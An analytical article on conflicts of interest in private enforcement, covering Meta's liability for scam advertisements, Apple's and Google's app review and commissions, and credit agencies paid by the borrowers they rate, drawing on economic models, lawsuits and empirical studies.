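In a simple example of their model, showing an advertisement to a user is worth $2 to an honest advertiser and $5 to a scammer. Each scam has a one-in-ten chance of costing the user $100, so the average loss is $10. Scammers are rare, and victims can't recover anything from them. The platform charges every advertiser $2, the most that honest ones will pay. If the platform blocks a scammer, it loses that $2 but saves, on average, a tenth of whatever it would owe a victim.

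| What the platform owes a victim | Its gain from blocking a scammer | Screening, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2 | None |
| $20 | $0 | None |
| $50 | $3 | Too little |
| $70 | $5 | Right |
| $100 | $8 | Too much |

The ideal level is $70 because Hua and Spier give equal weight to everyone's gains, including the scammer's. Blocking a scammer saves the user $10 and costs the scammer and the platform a combined $5, for a net gain of $5. At full liability the platform gains $8 from each block, so it spends more on screening than the net gain justifies.

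The argument for stopping at $70 depends entirely on counting as a benefit the $3 that the scammer keeps after paying the platform. If that $3 is left out, each block is worth $8, and making the platform pay the full $100 gives it the right incentive. Leaving out the $3 seems better for outright fraud, since the scammer's profit is the victim's money.

Hua and Spier also find that a platform needs less liability when harmful advertisers can be made to pay more themselves, and none if they can pay enough. Verification could help by giving victims and police somebody to pursue, although many scammers would still be abroad. Their model excludes higher charges for advertisers the platform has identified as harmful. They note that such charges, which resemble Meta's penalty bids, would give the platform more reason to keep those advertisers, so correcting the incentive would require more liability.

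The model also covers Meta's argument that scams damage trust and so hurt its own business. On a shopping platform, liability is unnecessary if buyers can see how hard the platform screens and take the whole risk into account, because they then pay less for goods on a badly screened platform and it loses money. Facebook's users cannot see how much Meta spends on screening and do not pay for the advertisements they see, so this pressure to screen is probably weak.

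A common objection to liability is that platforms will block too much, but this worry is more serious for ordinary posts than for paid advertisements. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what other people post. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that weakening it would push platforms to remove lawful speech and entrench large companies. A platform has little to lose by deleting an ordinary post, which earns it almost nothing, but it has a reason to keep up advertisements that bring in money. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is the same or higher when screening sometimes blocks honest firms by mistake, because the lost fees already make the platform reluctant to screen.

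That result assumes that the platform's fee equals an advertisement's full value to an honest firm. But a small shop may earn far more from its advertisements than it pays Meta for them, and Meta has little reason to consider what the shop would lose if it were blocked by mistake. If liability is high, platforms will probably block some honest firms, and a quick appeals process would matter more. Spier and Van Loo (2025) still conclude that economics does not justify a broad liability shield for platforms.

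### The lawsuits

Section 230 has protected platforms from suits over paid advertisements as well as posts. In 2009, a federal court in California dismissed a claim against Google by users whom an advertiser had tricked into buying cell phone services. The law protects a platform only for content that somebody else provides, so plaintiffs now often argue that Meta helps make and target the scams. Meta's software offered to write new versions of the Reuters reporter's get-rich-quick advertisements, which gives the argument some support.

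The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the scams. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta helped advertisers design fraudulent advertisements and find the people most likely to respond. The state also accuses Meta of misleading the public about its efforts against fraud. That claim concerns Meta's own statements, so Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to it.

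*Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one advertisement in the state's complaint offered a way to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days, and that Meta's Ad Library held over 2,000 versions of it. Rhode Island wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the scams and a court-appointed monitor. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it ignores the full range of its work against scams, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). The same article reports that a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion the day before, in a case about misleading consumers on data privacy. That case was not about scam advertisements, but the sum is 25 times the most Meta expected to pay in total fines over them, so its estimate of L may have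 been far too low.

Victims have had less success so far. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by investors who said Meta's AI tools had enabled fraud. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that the judge found federal securities law barred their state-law claims. Two more cases, over investor losses of nearly $30 million, failed for the same reason, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. These rulings do not settle whether Section 230 protects Meta when its software helps create a scam.

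*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta is relying on Section 230 in a case brought by financial advisers whom scammers impersonated. The judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" at an August hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In another case, Facebook users who lost money to fake advertisements are appealing to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping misleading content away from every user, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

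Plaintiffs are still filing new suits. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a class action by three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois, who also allege that Meta helped create and target the advertisements that deceived them.

An August 2026 ruling in litigation over social media addiction may make all these cases more expensive for Meta. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, so a platform that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 can't appeal that decision immediately. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms large and small will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. Even a case Meta eventually wins could now add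 to the cost of running scam advertisements, and Meta may have to hand over more internal documents during the litigation.

### Who repays the victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. Platforms owe nothing under that rule, although a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. The banks therefore have a strong reason to detect fraudulent payments, but they do not control the advertisements that lead to them.

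In November 2025, European Union negotiators provisionally agreed that a platform should repay a bank that has reimbursed a scam victim, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would give Meta a reason to stop ignoring valid reports, but it would do less to make Meta look for scams that nobody has reported. Hua and Spier cite earlier researchers' warning that rules protecting a platform while it is unaware of illegal content give it "perverse incentives" not to monitor.

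Meta's staff estimated that making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Verifying advertisers worldwide might cost $9.9 billion in the first year and would prevent only some of those losses. If it prevented 29% of them, matching the largest reduction in scam advertisements that Meta's tests found, it would save the company $2.7 billion. On these rough figures, the savings would not cover the cost of verifying advertisers worldwide, though they might well cover the cost of verifying them in Europe and Britain.

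## App review at Apple and Google

Apple and Google check apps before customers can download them from their stores, and they usually keep a share of what customers spend inside the apps. When a deceptive app sells subscriptions through a store, the store's income rises with every dollar the victims pay. This ties the store's income to deception more closely than Meta's income is tied to it, because Meta charges a scammer for advertising space regardless of how much the scammer takes from each victim.

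### Before and after release

Apple's review process is the better documented of the two, because Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, took Apple to trial in 2021 over its control of iPhone apps. *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) describes the process at the time. Software scanned each new app, and a person checked that the app matched its marketing description and that the permissions it requested made sense. For example, a reviewer might reject a tic-tac-toe game that requested access to health data. Apple had about 500 reviewers and said they finished 96% of reviews within 24 hours.

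The iPhone's operating system blocks much malicious software without reviewers' help. But it cannot detect when an app imitates another company's product or charges for something worthless, so human review matters most for catching scams.

Developers can change an app once it is in the store. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities but that developers later altered to commit financial fraud, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Apple also hears about bad apps from customers, researchers and reporters. Under its agreement with developers at the time of the trial, Apple alone decided whether to refund a purchase on which it had taken a commission.

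Google adopted automated review before Apple did. Android allows some rival stores besides Google's store, Google Play, and several of them carry apps that Google has banned.

### What the store earns from a bad subscription

In 2021 one iPhone app charged $5 a week to read QR codes, which the phone's own camera already did for free. MacRumors' *Study Finds Up to 2% of Top 1,000 Paid Apps* (2021) lists it among the scams that The Washington Post had found. A customer who forgot to cancel would pay $260 in a year. At current rates, before tax, the money would divide like this:

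| How the customer pays | Store's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, standard rate in the first year (30%) | $78 | $182 |
| Apple, small developer or a later year (15%) | $39 | $221 |
| Google Play in the US, Britain and much of Europe (10% plus a 5% billing fee) | $39 | $221 |
| On the developer's website, through a link in a US iPhone app | $0 | $260 |

The first two rows use the rates in Apple's *App Store Connect Help*. Google introduced its lower subscription rate in June 2026, though it can still take 30% of other purchases. The last row reflects a court order Epic won. Apple has collected no fee on the purchases in that row since April 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026). Apple charges a standard rate of 26% in the European Union (Apple, 2026).

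Someone who cancels a QR code reader subscription after four weeks has paid $20, of which Apple keeps $6 at the standard rate. A store that blocks the app probably loses most of that commission, because a customer who learns that the camera reads QR codes has no reason to buy a different reader. When Meta rejects an advertisement, another advertiser takes the slot.

However, commission can't explain every failure of review. About 80% of the apps in Apple's store were free at the time of the trial, and Apple earns little or nothing from most of them.

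### Counting bad apps

The Washington Post looked at the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in Apple's store on a single day in 2021 and judged 18 to be scams. Those 18 had taken an estimated $48 million, and Apple removed about two thirds of them. The 1.8% rate covers only top earners, where a successful scam would end up, so it is a poor estimate of the rate among the other two million or so apps.

One of the customers in the Post's article spent $19 on a television remote control app called "Smart Things" while looking for Samsung's official SmartThings. Willison (2021), in *Apple’s tightly controlled App Store is teeming with scams*, explains that he trusted Apple's review to keep out such an obvious imitation and assumed Samsung was charging for its own app. When review fails, customers' trust in it can make a scam more convincing. The judge in Epic's case described the same trust as a benefit,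 because customers who feel safe will try apps from small and unknown developers.

In March 2021, the security company Avast published a broader count, *Free trial” for Only $3,432 per Year*, of more than 200 apps that attracted people with a free trial and then charged them high recurring fees. Apple's store had 134 of them and Google's had 70, according to AppleInsider's *Scam apps have made more than $400 million on the App Store*. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated the apps' total sales at more than $400 million, about $365 million of it from Apple's store. Enterprise Times looked up 30 of the apps for *Fleeceware scams raking in the money* (2021) and found all of them still online. But it published the article only a day after Avast's announcement, so the check shows little about how quickly the stores respond to reports.

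Both counts are more than five years old, and nobody seems to have repeated either. The outside tests from 2026 mostly concern a different violation, apps that make fake nudes from photographs of real people. In January, *Broken Promises*, by the US watchdog Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The group says each company removed more than two dozen apps after it and the broadcaster CNBC asked about them.

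In a second test that spring, the Tech Transparency Project typed seven terms, such as "nudify" and "undress", into each store's search box from new accounts. It downloaded the top ten results for each term and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women. *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps from Apple's store could undress the women, as could 20 of the 49 from Google's. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells those advertisements itself. After the group and Bloomberg News shared the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

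Some of these apps are general photo editors, and a reviewer who didn't ask one to undress someone might never learn that it could. That excuse is weaker for an app that Apple advertises to people searching for "deepfake", and anyone at either company could have run the same seven searches. A few of the results are open to dispute. Reface's makers, for example, said that Google had investigated their app after the January report and found that it followed all the rules.

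Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 apps that advertise face swapping, usually as a joke to share with friends, and 109 of them could make fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. The researchers did not rely on suspicious search terms to find the apps. The result is good evidence that review does little to stop this type of app from being misused, but it doesn't show how many face-swap customers want nudes.

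Buyers of these apps generally get what they pay for. The victims are the people in the photographs, who have no purchase to cancel or refund to claim, so most of the harm costs the store nothing. Pressure has come from officials instead. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that the city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July. In October Apple began requiring developers to prevent and remove AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. US senators were still threatening action in November, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

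### Internal messages about review

Epic's lawyers obtained years of Apple's internal messages and picked those that helped their case. In 2012 Phil Schiller, a senior executive, complained to colleagues about scam apps and asked, "Is no one minding the store?" AppleInsider's *Phil Schiller expressed concern over scam apps as early as 2012* (2021) reports that he also objected to a fake palm reader. Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud engineering unit, compared the store's defenses to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight", according to 9to5Mac.

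SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Apple cited 2018 research in which iPhones accounted for 0.85% of malware infections and Android devices for 47.2%. The iPhone's operating system explains part of that gap, and the comparison leaves out scams that involve no malware, such as the QR code reader.

Apple also discovered two games about school shootings in its store, seven months after approving them. Staff blamed the speed of the review, which had taken 32 seconds for both games, according to documents quoted in the mjtsai blog post *Court Documents About Epic v. Google and App Store*. Axios (2021) seems to describe the same episode, reporting that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, forwarded a complaint about a game and that it was gone within 24 hours.

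These messages are good evidence of hasty review, but nobody in them cites commission as a reason to leave an app alone, whereas Meta's staff openly cited revenue. The judge did find that Apple invested little in the store and had been slow to hire reviewers or automate their work. We would expect an overseer that gains little by catching violations to spend little on detection, but a company may also neglect a service because it has no serious competitor.

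### Apple's case

According to Apple's latest fraud report, reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, including 371,000 that copied other apps, misled users or were spam. Apple also reported closing 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns, blocking nearly 195 million fake ratings and reviews, and stopping more than $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions.

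The $2.2 billion in the headline has little to do with deceptive subscriptions. Apple reports it under payment and card fraud, alongside 5.4 million stolen credit cards. Sellers usually have to refund payments made with stolen cards, so Apple has its own reasons to prevent them. That incentive is weaker when a customer agrees to pay $5 a week, because the customer has authorized the charge.

The number of rejections is more relevant, but it doesn't measure how many bad apps got through. Even if all 2 million rejections were correct, Apple's report would look the same whether 1% or 10% of the roughly 7.1 million approved submissions broke the rules. At 1%, Apple would have missed 71,000 violations, or about 3% of all violations. At 10%, it would have missed 710,000, or about 26%.

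To measure the share missed, someone independent would have to review a random sample of approved apps again, as the second team did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Apple's former head of app review testified that the error rate was around 15% in 2015. The judge considered that relatively small, but she did not explain in her order whether the rate included good apps that reviewers wrongly rejected. She dismissed the totals both sides cited, because a rejection rate "says nothing about the error rate".

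Apple's better argument is that it sells phones and could lose far more from a reputation for scams than it earns from the scams. In its own surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone buyers in most countries said security and privacy were an important part of their decision. The judge accepted that human review protects customers from fraud, and she found Epic's examples of scams too anecdotal to prove otherwise.

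But this pressure is strongest for failures that customers notice and blame on Apple. Someone who finds an unexpected charge may blame the developer, as Willison blamed Samsung. Customers also can't see how carefully Apple reviews apps, and an iPhone owner unhappy with the store would have to buy a different phone to leave it.

### Does commission explain the failures?

If commission drives enforcement, stores should act faster on rules that protect their commission than on rules that protect buyers. In one famous case that fits this prediction, Apple removed Fortnite in August 2020 on the same day that Epic added its own payment system to avoid Apple's 30% commission, while the school-shooting games stayed available for seven months.

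This is a poor comparison, though. Epic's chief executive had told Apple by email what Epic was going to do, according to TechSpot's *Apple has published their email war with Epic CEO Tim Sweeney*, so Apple did not have to detect anything. The violent game also disappeared within a day once Cook forwarded the complaint about it. Apple has also enforced subscription rules against a large company, rejecting LinkedIn's app over the wording of a subscription button even though an Apple employee admitted that Apple's own apps used the same wording.

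A fair test would compare how long each store takes, after the first credible report, to remove violations of both kinds that are equally obvious and involve developers of similar size. Neither store publishes the necessary data, and no outside study appears to have made the comparison.

Kosta Eleftheriou, a developer who had exposed several scam apps, sued Apple in 2021, alleging that it did little about such apps because it profited from them. iDrop News' *Scammers Have Earned Over $365 Million* argues that the commission on the apps Avast found would be trivial for a company that made $20 billion from its store in a year. At 30%, Apple's share of $365 million is about $110 million, or roughly half a percent of that year's income. Apple also earned the commission over several years, and at a lower rate if many of the developers were small.

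Meta's staff estimated that about 4% of its revenue came from higher-risk scam advertisements. For scams to provide 4% of $20 billion in annual App Store commissions, customers would have had to spend about $2.7 billion a year on them at the 30% commission rate. That is more than seven times what Avast found for Apple over the apps' whole lifetimes. Avast surely missed some scams, but it would have to have missed most of them for Apple's share to match Meta's.

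The apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in its second test had earned $122 million in total, of which the two stores would have received at most $37 million combined. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against the apps, writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that a later investigation by the same group put the two companies' revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. Sherman says this figure includes Grok, Elon Musk's general-purpose chatbot. Most of Grok's subscribers presumably pay for other things, and Grok was left out of the earlier count because it refused to undress women in the group's tests.

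The blocking threshold depends on what the store gains and loses on each case, so scam apps could be worth keeping even if together they earned Apple very little. At $78 per subscriber, the QR code reader is worth keeping if the average subscriber costs Apple less than $78 in complaints, refunds and lost loyalty. Small sums do make it less likely that executives would deliberately protect scam apps, since one scandal could cost more than years of commission. Neglect seems a more plausible explanation than a decision to keep the money.

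Recent changes in fees might allow a better test of whether commission makes Apple lenient. Apple now earns nothing when US customers pay on a developer's website, so if commission does make it lenient, it should be stricter with deceptive apps that collect money there than with those that use its own payment system. But Apple might be stricter with them anyway, because outside payments take business away from it. Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals* describes Apple's attempt to start charging for those purchases, so the opportunity for a test may also be brief.

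The evidence that commission weakens app review is so far weaker than the evidence on credit ratings or audits, where researchers have compared different ways of paying the overseer. For app stores, there are only counts of bad apps, some embarrassing messages and an incentive that could explain both.

### Casino-style apps in court

Courts have had to decide whether taking a commission makes a store responsible for what it sells. Since 2020, people who lost money on virtual slot machines have been suing Apple, Google and Meta. They say the games are illegal gambling under state laws, and that the companies processed payments for the games' virtual currency and kept a commission of up to 30%.

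The companies rely on Section 230, the same law that protects platforms in suits over advertising. In 2022 Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, ruled that it covered some of the players' claims but not those based on processing payments. The companies appealed, but the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Punts On Online Gamblers' Suits Against Tech Platforms*. Davila reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Profit's *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps* reports that he dismissed some claims under state laws, let most of the case proceed and allowed an immediate appeal. According to Tech Digest, he wrote that the core of the case was that the companies "improperly processed payments for social casino apps".

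In an April brief, Apple (2026) argues that the supposed duty over payments is really a duty not to distribute certain content for money, which Section 230 would protect it from. Google (2026) also argues that distributing content for pay is publishing. Both companies describe payment processing as a neutral tool offered to legal and illegal apps alike. The players answer that they are suing businesses for selling an illegal product and taking a cut, not for publishing anyone's speech. EPIC, a privacy group unconnected with Epic Games, supported the players in July in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

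If the players win, stores will stand to lose more from illegal apps that earn them a commission, and free apps will keep their protection. A store could avoid the risk by refusing to process an app's payments, but it would give up the commission. The ruling might not help the person who paid $260 for a QR code reader, because the players' argument depends on the sale itself being illegal. A buyer would first have to show that an overpriced subscription was fraud.

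## Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Investors paid for credit ratings until the early 1970s, when the big agencies began charging borrowers instead. The agencies kept rating the same kinds of bonds, so researchers can compare the ratings they gave when investors paid with those they gave when borrowers paid. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Meta's advertisements or Apple's apps.

### What a rating is for

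A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. Investors call bonds rated BBB- or higher "investment grade" and the rest "speculative" or "junk". A false pass here is a rating that makes a borrower look safer than it is. A low rating raises the interest the borrower must pay and puts the bond off limits to some buyers, though it seldom blocks the bond outright.

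John Moody published the first bond ratings, for railroads, in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that ratings affected what investors charged borrowers before any law relied on them. In 1936 the US Treasury barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In 1975 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), used ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies counted, which at first meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Private contracts also depend on ratings. Some loans, for example, become more expensive when the borrower's rating falls.

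All this gives borrowers a reason to buy ratings even if investors doubt them, so an agency loses less by issuing an inaccurate one.

### Why borrowers began to pay

Moody's and S&P used to sell their ratings to investors in printed manuals. Photocopiers made it easy for subscribers to share them, which may be why the agencies turned to borrowers for income, according to *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014). In 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. The new income paid for many more analysts. The agencies had only a handful before the change, but by 1995 S&P had 800 and Moody's 560.

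Regulators had doubts about ratings from the start. A division of Moody's rated the Penn Central railroad's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the railroad went bankrupt in 1970, although the division's staff had known for months that it might fail. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, found in the SEC's archives that its staff argued in 1973 over whether to write ratings into the new capital rule. Some thought market prices were a better guide to a bond's risk. The SEC adopted ratings anyway, after a securities dealers' association and others urged it to copy the New York Stock Exchange's rule. The final rule required ratings from two agencies rather than one, possibly as a check on inflated ratings.

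### The 1974 switch

Between 1970 and mid-1974, borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and the two agencies often rated the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. A stronger economy or a general loosening of standards would presumably have raised both ratings and left the gap between them much the same. A change in who paid S&P should have affected only S&P's ratings.

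The study covered corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. That rise lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year on an average bond, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

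S&P raised its ratings only where it had a greater conflict of interest, on bonds that probably brought higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply decided its old standards were too strict, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

The comparison does not show whether S&P's new ratings were too high or its old ones too low. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that the new ratings were better informed, because a borrower is more willing to share private information with an agency it hires. Companies tended to earn more in later years when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about them. Relative to investor-paid agencies, issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults.

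Bonsall and Jiang et al. could both be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still rate them too favorably. Private information might explain why ratings rose for weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside. It is a less natural explanation for the link with expected fees, unless S&P did more work for clients who paid more.

The SEC's 1975 rule may also have lowered the quality of ratings. Behr and colleagues compared companies that Moody's had rated by May 1975 with companies it first rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and followed both groups through 1987. At the same rating, companies in the later group were more likely to default. Borrowers had been paying Moody's since 1970, so a change in who paid can't explain the difference. Behr and colleagues think the rule guaranteed the agencies customers and so gave them less reason to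 be accurate. This does not invalidate the result of Jiang and colleagues, because the rule gave S&P and Moody's the same status.

### Long relationships and side payments

If an agency rates its clients favorably because it has better information about them, those clients should default less often than similar companies. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had higher ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate what they told it.

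India provides more direct evidence on whether payments affect ratings. Since 2010, agencies there have had to disclose whether a client also buys other services from them, such as advice on managing risk or how a merger would affect its rating. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that did not, and the more the company paid for them, the higher its rating tended to be. Yet among companies with the same rating, those that bought the services were more likely to default within a year.

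Catering explains both the extra defaults and why the agency that sold the advice was more optimistic than its rivals. Two other explanations each account for only one of these findings. Companies in trouble may be more likely to pay for advice, which could explain the defaults, and the agency may have had better information, which could explain its optimism. Catering apparently happened even though the agencies sold these services through separate subsidiaries, which are supposed to keep consulting income from influencing ratings.

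An agency can also gain business by rating all borrowers more generously. In April 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved US municipal bonds to the scale they already used for companies. This raised the ratings of more than half a million bonds, although Moody's said the borrowers had not become any safer. S&P left its ratings alone. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues found in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (2019) that Moody's and Fitch then charged larger fees and gained market share. The fee data came only from Texas and California.

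### Mortgage securities and competition

From 2000 to 2008, Moody's earned more from mortgage-backed and other structured securities than from any other type of debt. It downgraded them more than ten times as often as it upgraded them, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Municipal bonds, which brought in the least revenue, received slightly more upgrades than downgrades. But a nationwide fall in house prices would have hurt mortgage securities whoever paid for the ratings, so the contrast is weak evidence that Moody's inflated ratings to please issuers.

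Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* cites a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang, which found that agencies had adjusted ratings of structured securities in ways that helped clients at investors' expense. It also cites two studies by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that agencies became increasingly optimistic about securities from large clients, who gave them more business. A housing crash alone would not explain why an agency's optimism depended on the client's size.

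Griffin and colleagues found that competition made ratings of CDOs worse, and Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that it did the same for ordinary corporate bonds. As Fitch became a stronger competitor, the quality of ratings from S&P and Moody's fell. Competition normally helps the customer, and the customer here is the borrower, who wants a high rating more than an accurate one. However, Behr and colleagues describe the research on competition among agencies as mixed.

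### When reputation is not enough

The agencies usually answer that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped trusting them. Economists have modeled when the fear of losing that trust is strong enough to keep an agency honest.

Suppose an agency would lose $20 million of future business if investors caught it inflating a rating, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected loss is $2 million, so the agency would inflate the rating for an extra $3 million in fees but not for $1 million. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) reach a similar conclusion in a model where the agency rates both complex products and simpler ones. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than the complex products. Otherwise it may give honest ratings until investors trust it, then use that trust to sell inflated ones.

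Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) argue that ratings may be least reliable in a boom, because few borrowers default then. Investors seldom discover that a rating was inflated, and more of them take ratings at face value. If the chance of exposure in the example falls from 10% to 3%, the expected loss falls to $600,000, and the agency will inflate even for $1 million. In their model, competition between agencies can make ratings less reliable still, because borrowers can shop for the best one.

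Both arguments assume that investors can abandon an agency they no longer trust. If regulations require its ratings, it has even less to lose.

### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

The agencies have blamed their failures before 2008 on the complexity of mortgage securities. Herpfer and Maturana tested this excuse by studying much simpler contracts, corporate bank loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. About $900 billion of these loans depend on ratings alone. The agency's client has to pay the extra interest, while the agency itself neither pays nor receives it.

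In February 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion at these rates:

| Disney's rating | Interest above the benchmark rate | Yearly cost of that margin if Disney borrowed it all |
|---|---|---|
| AA- or better | 0.115% | $2.59 million |
| A+ or A | 0.130% | $2.93 million |
| A- | 0.140% | $3.15 million |
| BBB+ or BBB | 0.175% | $3.94 million |
| BBB- or lower | 0.300% | $6.75 million |

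Under this schedule, a downgrade from A+ to A would cost Disney nothing. The next notch, from A to A-, would cost it up to $225,000 a year. The median cost of a one-notch downgrade in the study was $520,000 a year.

The agencies' own rules tell them to ignore what a downgrade would cost the client. If they did, expensive downgrades would be as likely as free ones, other things being equal. Herpfer and Maturana examined 1,988 loans made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. On average, a company had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade in any quarter. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, or about 0.12 percentage points of interest, that chance fell to about 1.9%, a reduction of 26%. Downgrades also came about 155 days later for each standard deviation increase in cost.

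Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because a borrower shops before it chooses an agency and the study looked at what the agency did afterwards. Herpfer and Maturana compared each company with itself at different times. In a stricter test, they compared different periods of the same loan, after the bank and the borrower had fixed the schedule of rates, and the effect was about twice as large. Agencies were also more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to be more profitable.

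Some companies might have accepted steeper penalties for a downgrade because their managers expected the company to do well and avoid one. Any such effect should be strongest soon after the loan begins, when managers know things that outsiders do not. But leaving out the first two years hardly changed the result.

Companies facing a steep penalty also have more reason to hide bad news from the agency. To check this, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices fell by half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, a drop no borrower could hide. Even then, the agencies mostly downgraded companies that had less to lose from a downgrade, though this test relies on only 16 downgrades. For loans whose interest depends on accounting ratios instead of ratings, the study found no clear connection between steeper penalties and downgrades.

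Agencies may also hesitate to downgrade a borrower because the extra interest would itself weaken it, and this kinder explanation is harder to rule out. If it is right, agencies should have no special reason to grant upgrades that save clients money, but Herpfer and Maturana's evidence that they favor such upgrades is fairly weak. Herpfer and Maturana also found only mixed evidence that companies with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default than others with the same rating. The agencies' reluctance to downgrade is therefore better established than any errors it causes in ratings.

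### Who bears the loss

When a downgrade comes late, the lender goes without the extra interest that should compensate it for the greater risk. Banks seem to expect this, since they set a loan's initial interest margin about 6% higher when its average downgrade cost was one standard deviation higher. Some of the cost of lenient ratings therefore falls on borrowers, including those that would never have needed one.

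Banks sell many loans to mutual funds, pension funds and other investors, who often know less about the borrower than the bank does. Herpfer and Maturana found that investors initially paid less for loans on which a downgrade would cost the borrower more, but this discount began to shrink about a year after the loan was made. Three years after trading started, the price of these loans had risen by about 2% compared with others. Banks also sold them sooner. The third of loans with the least costly downgrades took about 470 days to reach the market, compared with about 200 for the rest.

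This suggests that banks pass much of the risk to buyers who do not charge enough for it, which would also give banks little reason to complain about slow downgrades. But the evidence comes from only 75 loans, and the prices are brokers' quotes rather than recorded sales.

### No change after the settlements

The US Justice Department sued S&P over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in February 2015. Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017, a little over a third of what it had earned from ratings in 2014. Both companies acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards and promised to do better. Neither case led to a finding of fraud.

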